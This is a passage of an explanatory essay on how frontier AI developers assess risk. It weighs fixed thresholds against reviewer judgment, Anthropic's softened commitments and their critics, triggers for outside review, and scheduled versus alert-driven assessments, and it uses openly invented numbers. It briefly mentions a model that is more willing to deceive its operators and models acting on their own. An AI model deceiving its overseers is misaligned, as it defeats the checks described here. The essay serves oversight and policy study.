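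Assessors who use judgment can consider evidence that no threshold covers. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of biological risk because of a gap in its filters, even though its models' abilities hadn't changed.

But the freedom to correct a bad rule is also the freedom to ignore a good one. Suppose a fixed limit gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. Reviewers who can overrule it correct 15 of the 20 mistakes, but they also wrongly overrule 10 of the good decisions, leaving 85 right answers. If commercial pressure raises the number of wrong overrulings to 20, only 75 answers are right, and the company would have done better to follow the rule. (These numbers are invented, and they treat all mistakes as equally bad. Wrongly releasing a dangerous model could be much worse than wrongly delaying a safe one.)

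Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to see it more positively. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. They preferred the third, dropping the promise openly and publishing more about the risks.

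They also warned of losing the signal a company sends by pausing, which is believable evidence that it takes the danger seriously because pausing is costly. A report that calls the risk unacceptable will not have the same effect if the company carries on. Anthropic also used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them, but it now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

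Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap offers a little evidence on how well the softer approach works. On April 2, 2026, less than six weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both are real steps, but launching a project is easier than showing that it has made a model safer.

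The duty to publish can also influence smaller decisions. Karnofsky says that when Anthropic's staff consider changing a filter or granting an exemption, someone often points out that the company would have to explain the decision in the next update of its safeguards report. This discourages careless changes while still allowing sensible ones.

A developer can combine the two approaches by fixing the procedure in advance and leaving the conclusion open. For example, it could promise that any model scoring above 58 will get an outside review within 60 days, and that it will publish the result. If 58 turns out to be too low, the mistake leads to an unnecessary review rather than a year's pause, so staff have less reason to hide a high score. The developer could still ignore the review, but it would have to do so publicly because the result would be published.

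The trigger for an outside review has to be hard to avoid. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic's February 2026 policy required one only if two conditions were met. The model had to be "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic itself had to judge that it had significantly redacted the report.

### What if models change faster than assessors can work?

Anthropic's pilot report took months, and its second Risk Report was less than three weeks old when the company assessed another new model.

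Hiring more assessors allows more models to be assessed but doesn't make each assessment faster. Suppose a holistic assessment takes 12 weeks and an important new model appears every 6 weeks. Over 48 weeks, one team could assess four of the eight models. A second team could assess the other four, but each result would still arrive 12 weeks after its model appeared, when the developer already had two newer ones.

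One solution is to assess a range of models instead of a single one. The assessors might conclude that the safeguards are adequate for any model that scores below 70 and has the same tools and users. They then only need to check that the next model falls within that range. This works if the score reflects the properties that affect risk, but a model could score 65 and still be much more willing to deceive its operators than the last one.

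A developer can also put strong safeguards in place before it knows whether it needs them, then continue the assessment during a limited release, as the Frontier Model Forum says some developers do. This approach suits the risk of misuse by people with few resources, who usually can't do much harm until a model is widely available. It is less suitable when the model might act on its own or a powerful group might steal the weights, because the harm could come before any release.

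The remaining option is to slow down, which in the example would mean waiting 12 weeks between models instead of 6. In the 2026 argument about the pace of AI development, Karnofsky opposed promising to slow down alone because he thought some competitors would see it as an opportunity. Some commenters replied that Anthropic should then publicly call for a general pause, and Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic's own reasoning required it to push harder for regulation.

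A wait that applied to every leading developer would give assessors time without putting any one company behind. A two-week wait might be long enough for a round of tests, but not for a 12-week assessment.

### On a schedule, after an alert, or both?

An alert flags a jump in ability quickly, but only if a test measures that ability. Scheduled assessments can reveal changes that don't affect test scores, such as a filter that someone switched off or staff who stopped reviewing a model's work. If a developer does a full assessment every six months, such a change goes unexamined for an average of three months before the next assessment begins. If only alerts trigger assessments, it could go unexamined indefinitely.

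Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets no fixed date for reassessing an unchanged model, although monitoring after release may reveal problems. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers may specify in advance both a performance gain and a length of time that would trigger a fuller assessment, however far the model seems to be from danger. The time limit accounts for tools and techniques that outsiders develop after a release.

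To compare the designs, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer makes 12 versions of a model a year. It spends one week testing each version and ten weeks on each full assessment. Under the scheduled design, it does two full assessments a year, each covering all its current models, and spends three weeks updating the latest assessment after an alert.

| Design | Work with 1 alert a year | Work with 8 alerts a year | Main weakness |
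|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests alone**, with safeguards fixed in advance for each score | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | Nobody examines what the tests don't measure |
| **Full assessment only after an alert** | 22 weeks | 92 weeks | If no alert goes off, nobody looks further |
| **Scheduled assessment**, with tests in between | 35 weeks | 56 weeks | A problem that tests can't detect may wait for months |

Tests alone are the best choice when a model is clearly weaker than others that assessors have already found safe. A small developer with such a model would gain little from a long report. Tests alone can also work for a more capable model if the threat is well understood and the safeguard is easy to apply, such as a filter that the developer switches on at a certain score. They are a poor choice if the developer plans to publish the weights of a model near a threshold, because the developer couldn't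 take the weights back if the tests turned out to be wrong.

Assessment after an alert is better when alerts are rare and the danger comes mainly from what the model can do. It also needs a safety buffer wide enough to cover the time the assessment takes. A wider buffer produces more alerts, and each alert requires ten weeks of work.

With these numbers, scheduled assessment takes less time overall when there are three or more alerts a year. It saves time by replacing a ten-week assessment with a three-week update, but the update will sometimes miss something. The design suits a leading developer whose models regularly set off alerts and pose risks that depend on safeguards and propensities as well as capabilities. It works only if a serious alert can bring the next full assessment forward. Otherwise, a model whose capabilities jumped just after one assessment could go almost six months without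 another.
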